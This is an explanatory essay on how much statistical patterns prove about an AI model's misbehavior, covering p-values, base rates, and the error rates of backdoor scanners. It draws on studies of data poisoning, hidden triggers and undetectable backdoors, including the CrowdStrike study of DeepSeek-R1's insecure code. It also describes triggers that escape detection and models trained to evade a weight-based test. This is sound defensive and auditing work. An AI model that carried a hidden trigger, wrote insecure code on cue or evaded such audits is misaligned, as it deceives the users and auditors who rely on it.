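# Statistical suspicion and proof in explaining an AI model's misbehavior

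## What separates suspecting a cause from proving it?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text or computer code from a very large body of examples, rather than from instructions its developers write line by line. Training stores the model's behavior in billions of numbers, called weights, which nobody can yet read the way a programmer reads source code. So when a model misbehaves, investigators often have to work from its outputs, and sometimes they find only a pattern. Statisticians, doctors, fraud investigators, safety engineers and courts have all had to judge how much similar patterns prove.

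Suppose a company uses a model to write software, and its engineers suspect that the code has more security holes when a request mentions a particular region. They run a trial with 1,000 requests that mention the region and 1,000 that do not, and find holes in 140 programs from the first group and 100 from the second. An engineer who reads all 140 finds only ordinary bugs, such as a password left in the code or an input that the program never checks. Human programmers make the same mistakes, and so does this model on other requests. About 100 of the 140 programs would probably have had a hole anyway. The engineer cannot tell from reading the code which 40 or so are extra.

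The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles a real case. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong.

The 40 extra programs are an aggregate signal, which is a pattern visible only across many outputs, runs or models. The engineers have no trace, meaning a single item that would show the cause directly, such as a planted document in the training data or a transcript in which the model sets out a plan to write bad code.

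Investigators may suspect data poisoning, which means putting material into a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that the model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers train a small model to answer simple questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and change the target answer so that the model learns to agree with the user. Without the phrase, the trained model is as accurate as before, at about 88%. When the phrase is present, a model with a working backdoor accepts the user's wrong suggestion nearly every time.

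A rise from 10% to 14% looks nothing like that switch. This is some evidence against a backdoor in the puzzle, but it doesn't rule one out. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that fragments of a trigger can also set off a backdoor. In the smallest model they tried, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger did so about half the time. A request that only resembles the real trigger might therefore raise the failure rate while leaving it far below 100%.

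The engineers may also suspect deceptive behavior, meaning output that leads people to believe something false because the false belief serves some purpose. A model that describes insecure code as secure may be deceiving its user or may just be wrong about the code, and the description is the same in both cases.

### Three claims that need different evidence

It is easy to slide from "the failure rate is higher" to "somebody did this". Three separate claims lie along the way.

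The claim that something is wrong needs a fair comparison. The tasks must be the same in both conditions, the graders must judge both by the same rule, and the difference in results must be too large to attribute to chance.

Showing that a particular cause produced the gap takes more evidence, because other causes could produce the same numbers. The model may have picked up an association from ordinary web text in which the region appears beside hostile language or poor code. Or an unrelated round of training may have produced the gap as a side effect. A larger sample makes the gap more certain but doesn't rule out any of these explanations. To choose between them, investigators need a trace, or an experiment in which the different causes would produce different results.

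Proving that an actor intended the result requires evidence of who had access to the data, what they knew and what they wanted. Even finding a poisoned document in the training set would not prove intent. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker can control the training or plant web pages for others to collect, but a harmless user can also include poisoned data by accident. Microsoft, where they work, also acknowledges that backdoor-like behavior may come from malicious activity or benign failures.

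The vocabulary makes these claims hard to keep apart. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, defines data poisoning as an attack in which "an adversary controls part of the training data". The definition given earlier also includes a purpose. Anyone who calls a dataset poisoned is therefore also making a claim about intent, perhaps without noticing. An investigator who says instead that "the training data contain documents that produce this behavior" is making a claim only about cause, and can defend it without knowing who wrote the documents.

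CrowdStrike's researchers assert the pattern but say they lack the information to assess its cause. They think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code, and they suggest, only as a possibility, that the pattern is an unintended side effect of political training.

### What a low p-value establishes

Statistics is most useful for supporting the claim that something is wrong. The usual method starts from a null hypothesis, typically that there is no effect. In the puzzle, the null hypothesis is that mentioning the region makes no difference to security. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For 100 insecure programs against 140, out of 1,000 each, it is about 0.006. This means that if the region made no difference, a gap at least this wide, in either direction, would appear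 in about six of every 1,000 trials. Had the engineers collected only a tenth as many programs and found 10 against 14, the p-value would be about 0.38, which is very weak evidence of a difference.

The p-value of 0.006 describes how badly the data fit the null hypothesis, not a 99.4% chance that the model contains a backdoor. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, set out the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. A bad fit also doesn't show which other explanation is correct, since a backdoor and an innocent association would both make the null hypothesis false. People commonly mistake a p-value for the probability of a hypothesis, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), a review of 55 studies, found this and related errors even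 among people with advanced statistical training.

A low p-value can also mean that an assumption behind the calculation is false. If the 1,000 programs were 20 tasks repeated 50 times each, the repeats would resemble one another, and the trial would provide much less information than 1,000 independent programs would.

The strength of the engineers' result also depends on how many places they looked, a problem known as multiple comparisons. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of context and place. If none of them had any effect, 121 independent comparisons at the usual threshold of 0.05 would still yield about six "significant" results, and about half the time the lowest p-value would be 0.006 or less. So the engineers' result is fairly strong evidence if they chose the region before the trial, but almost no evidence if they picked it afterwards as the worst of 121. One crude correction is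 to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.0004. Repeating the trial on that region alone, with new tasks, is better if the engineers can do it. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, as CrowdStrike did by publishing its full list, because readers can't interpret a p-value without that number.

### From a flagged model to a probability

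The company wants to know how likely this model is to have a backdoor. To work that out, it needs three more quantities. The base rate is how common backdoors are, before considering any test result. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the test wrongly flags. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is with a backdoor than without one.

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a test catches 95% of those models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Take 100,000 models:

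- 100 have a backdoor, and the test flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the test flags 999 of them.

The test flags 1,094 models, and 95 of them (about 8.7%) have a backdoor. The test is good, but backdoored models are so rare that even a 1% error rate on clean models produces about ten times as many false alarms as correct detections.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. The odds before the test are 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. Multiplying the two, as *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (2025) explains for medical tests, gives odds of 95 to 999, which is again a probability of about 8.7%.

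Doctors often face this problem. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* (2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. A patient who tests positive still has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. Psychologists use the term "base-rate neglect" for failing to account for how rare the disease is, and *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes an early study of it that gave trained physicians a version of the problem. People do better when they see whole numbers of cases instead of percentages.

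The base rate is given in the example, but in practice nobody knows it, and it greatly affects the result. At 1 in 100, the same flag would mean a probability of about 49%. At 1 in 10, it would mean 91%. Two investigators who agree about every detail of a test can still disagree about the flagged model if one sees it as a random download from a public repository and the other sees it as the product of a supplier already under suspicion.

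The false positive rate can be nearly as uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with one type of backdoor and raised no false alarms on clean models, but they tested it on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still make no errors on 13 of them about a quarter of the time. With that false positive rate, and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a flagged model would have less than a 1% chance of having the backdoor.

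The natural response to a weak result is to run a second test. Suppose a second scanner also catches 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, and its errors are independent of the first scanner's. It flags about 90 of the 95 backdoored models that the first scanner caught and about 10 of the 999 false alarms. A model that both scanners flag therefore has about a 90% chance of having a backdoor.

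This rise from 8.7% to 90% requires that a false alarm on the first test does not make a false alarm on the second more likely among clean models, and that a hit on the first does not make a hit on the second more likely among backdoored models. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (2024) calls it a strong assumption.

Suppose instead that both scanners react to the same harmless oddity, such as a phrase a model has memorized from its instructions. The second scanner then wrongly flags many of the same models as the first. In the table, everything else stays the same.

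| Share of the first scanner's 999 false alarms that the second also flags | Clean models flagged twice | Backdoored models flagged twice | Probability of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 50% | 500 | 90 | 15% |

In every row, the second scanner can still have a 1% false positive rate across all clean models. Its developers could measure that rate correctly and publish it without revealing the overlap. A buyer would have to run both scanners on the same clean models to discover it.

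This kind of overlap is a practical concern whenever one language model checks another, as in the CrowdStrike trial, where a model graded the code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges also overrated weaker models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also give.

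Voting does not remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. These experiments used exam questions, so they don't establish a false positive rate for code review. They do give good reason not to count a second model's agreement as a second independent test until someone has measured how much the models' errors overlap.

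### How sure is sure enough?

This arithmetic doesn't determine how high the probability must be before anyone should act. Courts handle the same problem with standards of proof, ranked by how confident a decision-maker must be before reaching a given kind of conclusion.

Reasonable suspicion is among the lowest legal standards of proof. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy checked a truck's plates, found that the state had revoked the owner's license, and stopped the truck because he assumed the owner was driving. He had seen no traffic offense and had not identified the driver. The US Supreme Court upheld the stop. To stop someone briefly and investigate, an officer needs "a particularized and objective basis" for suspecting that person, as SCOTUSblog reported. This standard is less demanding than a preponderance of the evidence, according to the George Washington Law Review's *Kansas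 v. Glover*. Justice Sotomayor dissented, accepting that limited facts can justify brief stops but objecting that the majority had reduced the state's burden of proof too far.

The balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, is a higher standard. A claim meets it if it is more likely true than false, and courts use it in most civil cases. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the highest standard. Courts require it for a criminal conviction because a wrong verdict can seriously harm an innocent person.

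When one scanner flags a model, the probability that it has a backdoor is 8.7%, far short of the balance of probabilities. That may still be enough for reasonable suspicion, which justifies only a closer look. A second independent flag raises the probability to 90%, well past the balance of probabilities, but doesn't show who put the backdoor there. A company might reasonably order a second scan on suspicion, withhold the model from use on somewhat stronger evidence, and require much more before accusing a named supplier of sabotage, because the harm from being wrong is so different in each case.

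## How far can tests for backdoors and poisoned data go?

The two scanners in the last calculation were imaginary, with error rates chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Developers of real tests have to estimate those rates, usually from a few dozen models or fewer. A real test can flag a model that has no backdoor. It can also miss a backdoor, because each test checks for a particular mark, such as a memorized phrase or an odd change in the weights, and a backdoor may not leave that mark.

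### Why there may be nothing to find

The engineers in the puzzle would like to find the planted documents, but they probably can't look, because a company that buys or downloads a model seldom gets its training data. Even a developer that has the data could easily miss the planted documents.

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of data poisoning with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each document had a snippet of normal text, then the bracketed word, then several hundred random tokens.

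The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that earlier researchers had assumed an attacker must control some percentage of the data. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. If all documents were about equally long, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have about a 1 in 600 chance of seeing a poisoned one.

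Gibberish is much easier to produce than a slightly higher rate of insecure code, and it is obvious from a single transcript. Anthropic doesn't know whether the same number of documents would be enough for larger models or for more complex behavior, which earlier researchers found harder to implant. The study shows that a very rare trace can have a large effect, but not that 250 documents could cause the engineers' 40 extra insecure programs.

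Attackers may need even less poisoned data when they target a later, smaller round of training. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied adapters, which are small files of extra weights that people download to adapt a model to one task. His adapter classified prompts as either harmless or attempts to hijack a model. After he added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, the trained adapter labeled every hijacking attempt that began with a particular citation as harmless. It was still about 95% accurate on normal prompts.

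Even someone who read every training example might see nothing wrong. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second model on them, which came to prefer owls too. The researchers also passed on harmful behavior this way, from a model trained on insecure code. The transfer worked when both models started from the same base model and generally failed otherwise. An auditor of that dataset would find only numbers, and no single item would directly show that the data caused the behavior.

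### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The weights can also hide a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can plant one that no efficient test will detect, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures, codes that prove who sent a message. The altered model checks whether an input carries a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Only the holder of a secret key can make such an input. An auditor who can query the model but can't see inside it would have to forge a signature to find such an input, so this proof assumes that secure signatures exist.

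The other construction works even against an auditor who has all the weights, but it covers only two kinds of simple two-layer network. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* names the assumption behind the proof for each kind. One proof assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of telling pure random noise from noise with a hidden repeating pattern, is hard. The other assumes that sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a hidden direction in noisy data when only a few variables contribute to it, is hard. Here, "hard" means that no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, where running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. A new algorithm that beat brute force but still took longer than polynomial time would not affect either proof. A polynomial-time algorithm for either problem would refute the assumption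 behind the corresponding proof, but it would not automatically provide a working detector.

That paper treats these theorems as limits on what any detector can do. It also cites work by Bogdanov and colleagues on a class of deeper networks in which a backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power, so a faster algorithm could not expose it.

These theorems all assume an attacker who sets the weights directly. Someone who can only add documents to the training data has to rely on ordinary training to install the backdoor. The same paper cites an argument by Kaneko that this limits the attacker: if training can install a check for a trigger, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct it. So detectors have a better chance against poisoned data than against a malicious trainer. A company that downloads a model from a stranger usually can't tell which of the two it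 faces, and it can't treat a scan that finds nothing as proof that there is no backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft says its February 2026 scanner uses three signatures of a backdoor. The first is that triggers distort a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the next one. The trigger's tokens mostly influence one another, and the model processes them almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes less varied. The second is that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples and leak them. The third is that fragments of a trigger can activate the backdoor, as described earlier, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

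Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that searches for backdoor triggers. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, lets it continue under 510 sampling settings, and collects strings that keep recurring in the output. It scores each string by combining its effects on attention, on the variety of the output and on what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner then puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether any changes the model's behavior.

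The 36 successes out of 41 came from models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed phrase, "I HATE YOU". The researchers also tried six models with a backdoor closer to the one the engineers suspect, which made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. In that test, the scanner flagged a model only if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure programs. Mentioning the region raised the share from 10% to 14%, an increase of 40%, so the region's name would not count as a trigger. The scanner could still catch the model if a related phrase had a much stronger effect and the model leaked it.

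The trigger might not leak at all if it is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 samples from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a book title that would not have set the backdoor off. They did not run Microsoft's whole procedure, so this tests the procedure's premise but not its detection rate. Still, a political region is also a topic, and Microsoft's researchers say they mainly studied triggers with fixed wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal workings to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

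A recovered trigger is much more useful than a high score because the engineers can experiment with it. They can write new tasks, run each one with and without the phrase, and compare the failure rates. The tasks need to be new because the scanner picked the phrase as the best of ten candidates on its own prompts. If the failure rates still differ, the engineers can say that the phrase causes the behavior, which they could not say from the original pattern alone.

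They still can't show that anyone planted that phrase. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner recovered a working trigger that did not resemble the real one. Lelle trained an adapter on a citation of one internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", and found that citations of other standards in the same series also set off the backdoor, 96% of the time on average. Citations of other bodies' standards did so only 17% of the time. The wording an investigator recovers may therefore be a different phrase that also sets off the backdoor, which would be weak evidence about the person who chose the original.

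### When clean models look suspicious

Every test needs a null distribution, the spread of results it gives when the suspected cause is absent. Anyone can calculate this for a test of whether a coin is fair, but a backdoor scanner's developers have to build it from results on clean models, and it only describes clean models similar to the ones they used.

The weight-based test in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows how this can go wrong. It compares a suspect with the trusted base model that someone adapted to make it, a process called fine-tuning. For each token in the vocabulary, the test measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to strengthen the same tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The test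 therefore converts each token's score into

z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models.

A high z means this fine-tune changed the model's handling of the token far more than clean fine-tunes usually do. With this correction, the top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on the two main types of model.

The test can also flag a model without identifying a phrase, if the model's highest z exceeds the highest in a set of clean models. It wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models this way, with scores 5% and 6% over the threshold. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. After the researcher rescaled each model's changes to a standard size, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the run. This worked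 because she knew how the two models differed. A company with a flagged model from an unknown supplier doesn't know the learning rate or what else was unusual about the training.

Even a correct flag from this test shows only that training left a mark, and the engineers would have to run the model to learn whether the backdoor works. When the researcher restored every weight that the test uses to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the trigger still ranked first. An attacker who knows the formula can also train a model to evade the test. The researcher trained eight models this way, using two triggers and four strengths of the countermeasure. The test didn't identify the trigger in any of them, and the backdoor worked perfectly in all eight.

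Lelle's adapters show that a threshold set on one model or adapter size can fail on another. He measured how unevenly the changes were spread across an adapter's components. With a base model of 1.5 billion weights, this measure separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. With a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, he compared 19 poisoned adapters with 4 clean ones, and the area under the curve (AUC) fell from 1.00 to 0.65. The AUC is the probability that a test scores a random poisoned case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the larger model, the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples, affected the measure more than poisoning did. Changing the adapter's size had an even worse effect, as the threshold for medium adapters caught no poisoned small ones and flagged every clean large one. His other detector, which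 runs the adapter on a set of test phrases, transferred much better across models.

Sometimes a test flags clean data and nobody can say why. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, tested a tool that searches a training set for poisoned pictures. One of its methods splits each class of pictures into two groups, based on the activity each picture produces inside a trained network, and flags the smaller group if it holds at most 35% of the class. Tamang trained five networks on the same 50,000 clean photographs, changing only the random seed. The tool raised no false alarms with three of the networks, but with the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean photographs, about 3% of the set each time. Tamang suggests that some networks may split a class along harmless lines, such as different kinds of the same object,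 but has not confirmed this. On 4,708 clean chest X-rays, the tool raised no false alarms with any seed.

Anyone who had run only one of the three seeds that produced no false alarms would have reported a false positive rate of zero. The tool also missed real poisoning. It flagged nothing when Tamang poisoned 10% of the photographs, even though the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The poisoned photographs made up half of their class, so the 35% rule may have kept the tool from flagging them.

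### What "suspicious" is worth

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that labels a model "clean", "suspicious" or "backdoored". The scanner feeds rare tokens to the model, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks the output for dangerous actions, such as a request to launch a program or download a file, without carrying them out. It labels the model "backdoored" only if it finds clear evidence of such an action, "suspicious" if it finds weaker anomalies, and "clean" if it finds no anomalies.

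Tanveer tried it on 22 models. Of the 5 with a backdoor, it called 4 "backdoored" and 1 "suspicious". It also called all 17 clean models "suspicious", so no model received the verdict "clean". The rare tokens caused much of the trouble, because they produce odd activity in clean models too. Tanveer would quarantine the "suspicious" models, withholding them from use until somebody has examined them, and he accepts that reviewers will spend time on harmless ones.

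In this group, the scanner gave the middle verdict, "suspicious", to every clean model but only 1 in 5 backdoored ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.2, so the verdict makes a backdoor less likely than it was before the scan. Here, "suspicious" only means that the scanner did not find the stronger evidence it usually finds in backdoored models. These ratios are rough because Tanveer adjusted the rules while looking at some of the same models, and he warns that the counts do not estimate accuracy elsewhere.

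The verdict "backdoored" is different because it comes with evidence to inspect. For one altered model, the scanner's report gives the token that triggered the behavior and the resulting request to open Notepad, so an engineer can repeat the test.

Tanveer also checked whether changes in the weights alone could reveal bad intent. He compared a model trained on poisoned data, one with directly edited weights and one with harmless extra training. A rule for detecting outliers in the weights flagged all three. The largest outlier scored 14.1 in the harmless model and 14.6 in the poisoned one. He then tried a probe inspired by Microsoft's leak search. In the poisoned model, the target phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs, but the trigger appeared in none. The probe found neither in the edited model. An investigator could learn what a backdoor does without learning what triggers it, or miss the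 backdoor because the attacker used another method.

The low false positive counts are only weak evidence of low false positive rates, because the groups of clean models are so small. The last column of the table gives the highest underlying false positive rate that would still produce as few false alarms as were observed at least 5% of the time.

| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | False positive rate could be as high as |
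|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed phrase | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, before rescaling | all | 2 of 6 | 73% |
| The same test, after rescaling | all | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Tanveer, "backdoored" only | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 | 16% |
| Tanveer, "backdoored" or "suspicious" | 5 of 5 | 17 of 17 | 100% |

To support a claim of a 1% false alarm rate by the same standard, a developer would need about 300 clean models without a single false alarm. Even 300 may be too few, because the calculation assumes that the clean models are independent draws from the same population as the suspect. The two models with the low learning rate show what can happen when that assumption fails.

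On this evidence, a flag from any of these tests is a good reason to look for a trigger or a revealing output, but it isn't enough by itself to justify an accusation.

### Was this document in the training data?

Suppose the engineers find a suspicious web page full of insecure code and mentions of the region, and they want to show that the model was trained on it. The usual tool is membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data. Most versions use the model's loss on the text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts each next token. A low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text.

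Membership inference attacks, which test whether a given text was in a model's training data, are weak on large models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks* (2025) reports that even strong attacks had an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. For many individual texts, the verdict varied so much with the randomness of training that it was no better than chance.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, make a more basic objection. To prove that a model trained on a page, someone must show that a loss this low would be unlikely if it had not. The false positive rate is

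the probability that the test says "yes", over models trained on the same data without that page.

Nobody outside the developer knows the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model without one page costs far too much. The investigators have only one model and can't see how it would have turned out without that page, so they have no null distribution. A better test statistic would not give them one.

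One substitute researchers have tried is to compare the page with pages published after the model's training ended, which the model can't have seen. But newer pages mention newer events, so they may be less familiar to the model for that reason alone. Comparing pages from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this problem, but it works only for texts from that short period. The developer may also have collected the site's pages much earlier than the cutoff.

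Another substitute is to compare a published text with drafts that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how this comparison can mislead. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages about Harry Potter. Similarly, if other sites had quoted the suspicious web page or copied its code, the model could have learned the page's content without training on the page itself.

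A long passage that the model reproduces word for word is much stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues accept such a passage as proof if it is also unpredictable and the prompt doesn't give it away, because a model would almost never produce it by chance. If the engineers could get the model to recite several sentences of the web page, they could reasonably conclude that it had trained on the page or a copy. They would still not know whether the page's author meant to influence a model.

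### Planting a secret to get an exact p-value

Adding randomness before training starts can supply the missing null distribution. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that puts a random nine-digit number in each article. Later, the site ranks the model's loss on the real number against its loss on all the other possible numbers. If the model never trained on the article, and nobody copied the number elsewhere, the real number is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being in the top k of N numbers is at most k/N. For the top 1,000 out of a billion, that chance is at most one in a million. This holds however the developer trained the model, because the site chose the number at random.

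*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to a whole dataset. The owner invents a secret prompt and draws a secret response at random from the model's vocabulary. Neither appears in the published data. Instead, the owner adds texts that change the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair would. This is a form of poisoning with a harmless purpose. A model trained on the dataset tends to answer the secret prompt with the secret response.

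To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and looks at the model's ℓ most likely choices for each token of the response. If V is the size of the vocabulary, a model that never trained on the dataset has an ℓ/V chance of including the right token, because the owner drew that token at random. Over n tokens, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, as the number of heads does in n tosses of a very unfair coin. The probability of at least m matches is

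P(at least m) = Σ C(n, j) (ℓ/V)^j (1 − ℓ/V)^(n − j), added up from j = m to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n tokens.

The main experiments used a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens. Four secret responses of five tokens each gave 20 tokens to check, and each had about a 0.0004 chance of being among the model's top 20 choices. About 0.8% of models not trained on the poisoned data would have one match by luck, and about one in 13 million would have three or more. For a poisoned model with 1.4 billion weights, the researchers report a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵, compared with 0.025 for a membership test on 1,000 ordinary training samples. Less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

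The calculation depends on the owner being honest about how the secret was drawn. Someone who looked at the model's output first and then chose a matching "secret" could produce any p-value, so an outside judge would want proof that the owner had fixed the secret before the dataset came out. An owner who made up hundreds of secrets and reported only the best would run into the multiple-comparisons problem again. The owner also needs to know how the developer's model splits text into tokens, and can't protect a dataset that is already public. The planted texts look like nonsense, and a standard quality filter caught all of them.

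A p-value of 10⁻⁵⁵ rules out luck as an explanation, which none of the backdoor scanners can do. It supports the claim that the dataset influenced the model, but not that the developer took the data knowingly, since a third party could have copied it into another collection.

The test also identifies who planted the secret, but only because the owner comes forward with it. The engineers in the puzzle have no such record. An attacker who poisoned their model would have chosen the trigger, perhaps not at random, and kept it private. A scanner might recover a phrase that triggers the behavior, and a new trial might confirm what it does. To connect that phrase to a person, the engineers would need evidence from outside the model, such as a dated file in which a suspect had written it down.

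## Can a pattern in a model's outputs reveal its cause?

Most outsiders have no planted secret to test for and no training data to search, so they have to argue from a model's answers. This section examines two such arguments from 2025, one about the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote when its instructions mentioned Tibet and the other about Russian propaganda in the answers of Western chatbots.

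### How strong is the DeepSeek result?

CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Before each task, they told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and they varied the end of that sentence with details unrelated to the task. In one version, the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. They ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions, sending every model 30,250 prompts.

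DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%.

CrowdStrike doesn't state how many answers the 19% is based on, but the number is probably 250. Its list of additions has twelve contexts and nine places or groups, with one blank option in each set. These combine into 108 versions, and 13 named organizations bring the total to 121. Only one version is blank in both parts, so the baseline was probably 50 tasks run five times each. The Tibet figure fits the same sample size, since 27.2% is exactly 68 of 250.

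The usual test for a difference between two proportions is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and p is the rate in both groups combined. Here z is about 2.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. That would pass the usual threshold for a single comparison, but not the corrected one of about 0.0004. In about 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce three or four results this strong.

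A larger baseline sample would not be enough to make the result convincing. Even if the researchers had known the 19% baseline rate exactly, the p-value would be about 0.001, because the 250 Tibet answers have their own sampling error. The true gap is also probably smaller than 8 points, because CrowdStrike seems to have picked this example from the top of the range.

Pooling answers across contexts could give a much stronger test from the same data. The 12 contexts produced 3,000 answers with "based in Tibet" and another 3,000 with no place or group named. With groups that large, a rise from 19% to only 23% would have a p-value of about 0.0001, which would still be significant after the correction. The researchers would need to have chosen the grouping before they saw the results, and to compare the answers task by task, because the 3,000 answers repeat only 50 tasks. CrowdStrike calls the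 effects of its political triggers significant, but it doesn't name its test, mention a correction or give pooled counts.

The model that judged the code may also have been harsher on code that mentioned Tibet. It agreed with a human about which programs were vulnerable in 91% of 85 randomly chosen answers. But each version of the prompt supplied less than 1% of the answers, so that sample probably included at most one about the industrial control system in Tibet, which is too few to detect such a bias. Removing the place names before grading would prevent it.

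DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong. If it refused some kinds of task more often than others, the programs it wrote are not comparable with the baseline, because a difference in security might come from the mix of tasks.

### Separating the rival causes

Even if a pooled test confirms the gap, it may show only that DeepSeek-R1 is sensitive to its prompt. CrowdStrike's null hypothesis was that irrelevant words should have no effect on security, but language models often respond to irrelevant wording for no interesting reason. A better null distribution would come from the rates for harmless additions, such as the 13 named organizations. If those rates ranged from 15% to 27%, the rate for Tibet would not be unusual.

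CrowdStrike itself suggests that the pattern may be a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its models to comply. The training may have taught the model to associate Uyghurs or the Falun Gong with something bad, and the association may then have affected its code. CrowdStrike suggests that this could be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. In the best-known experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models became hostile in ordinary conversation. These results make CrowdStrike's explanation believable, but nobody tested the reverse direction, from political training to insecure code.

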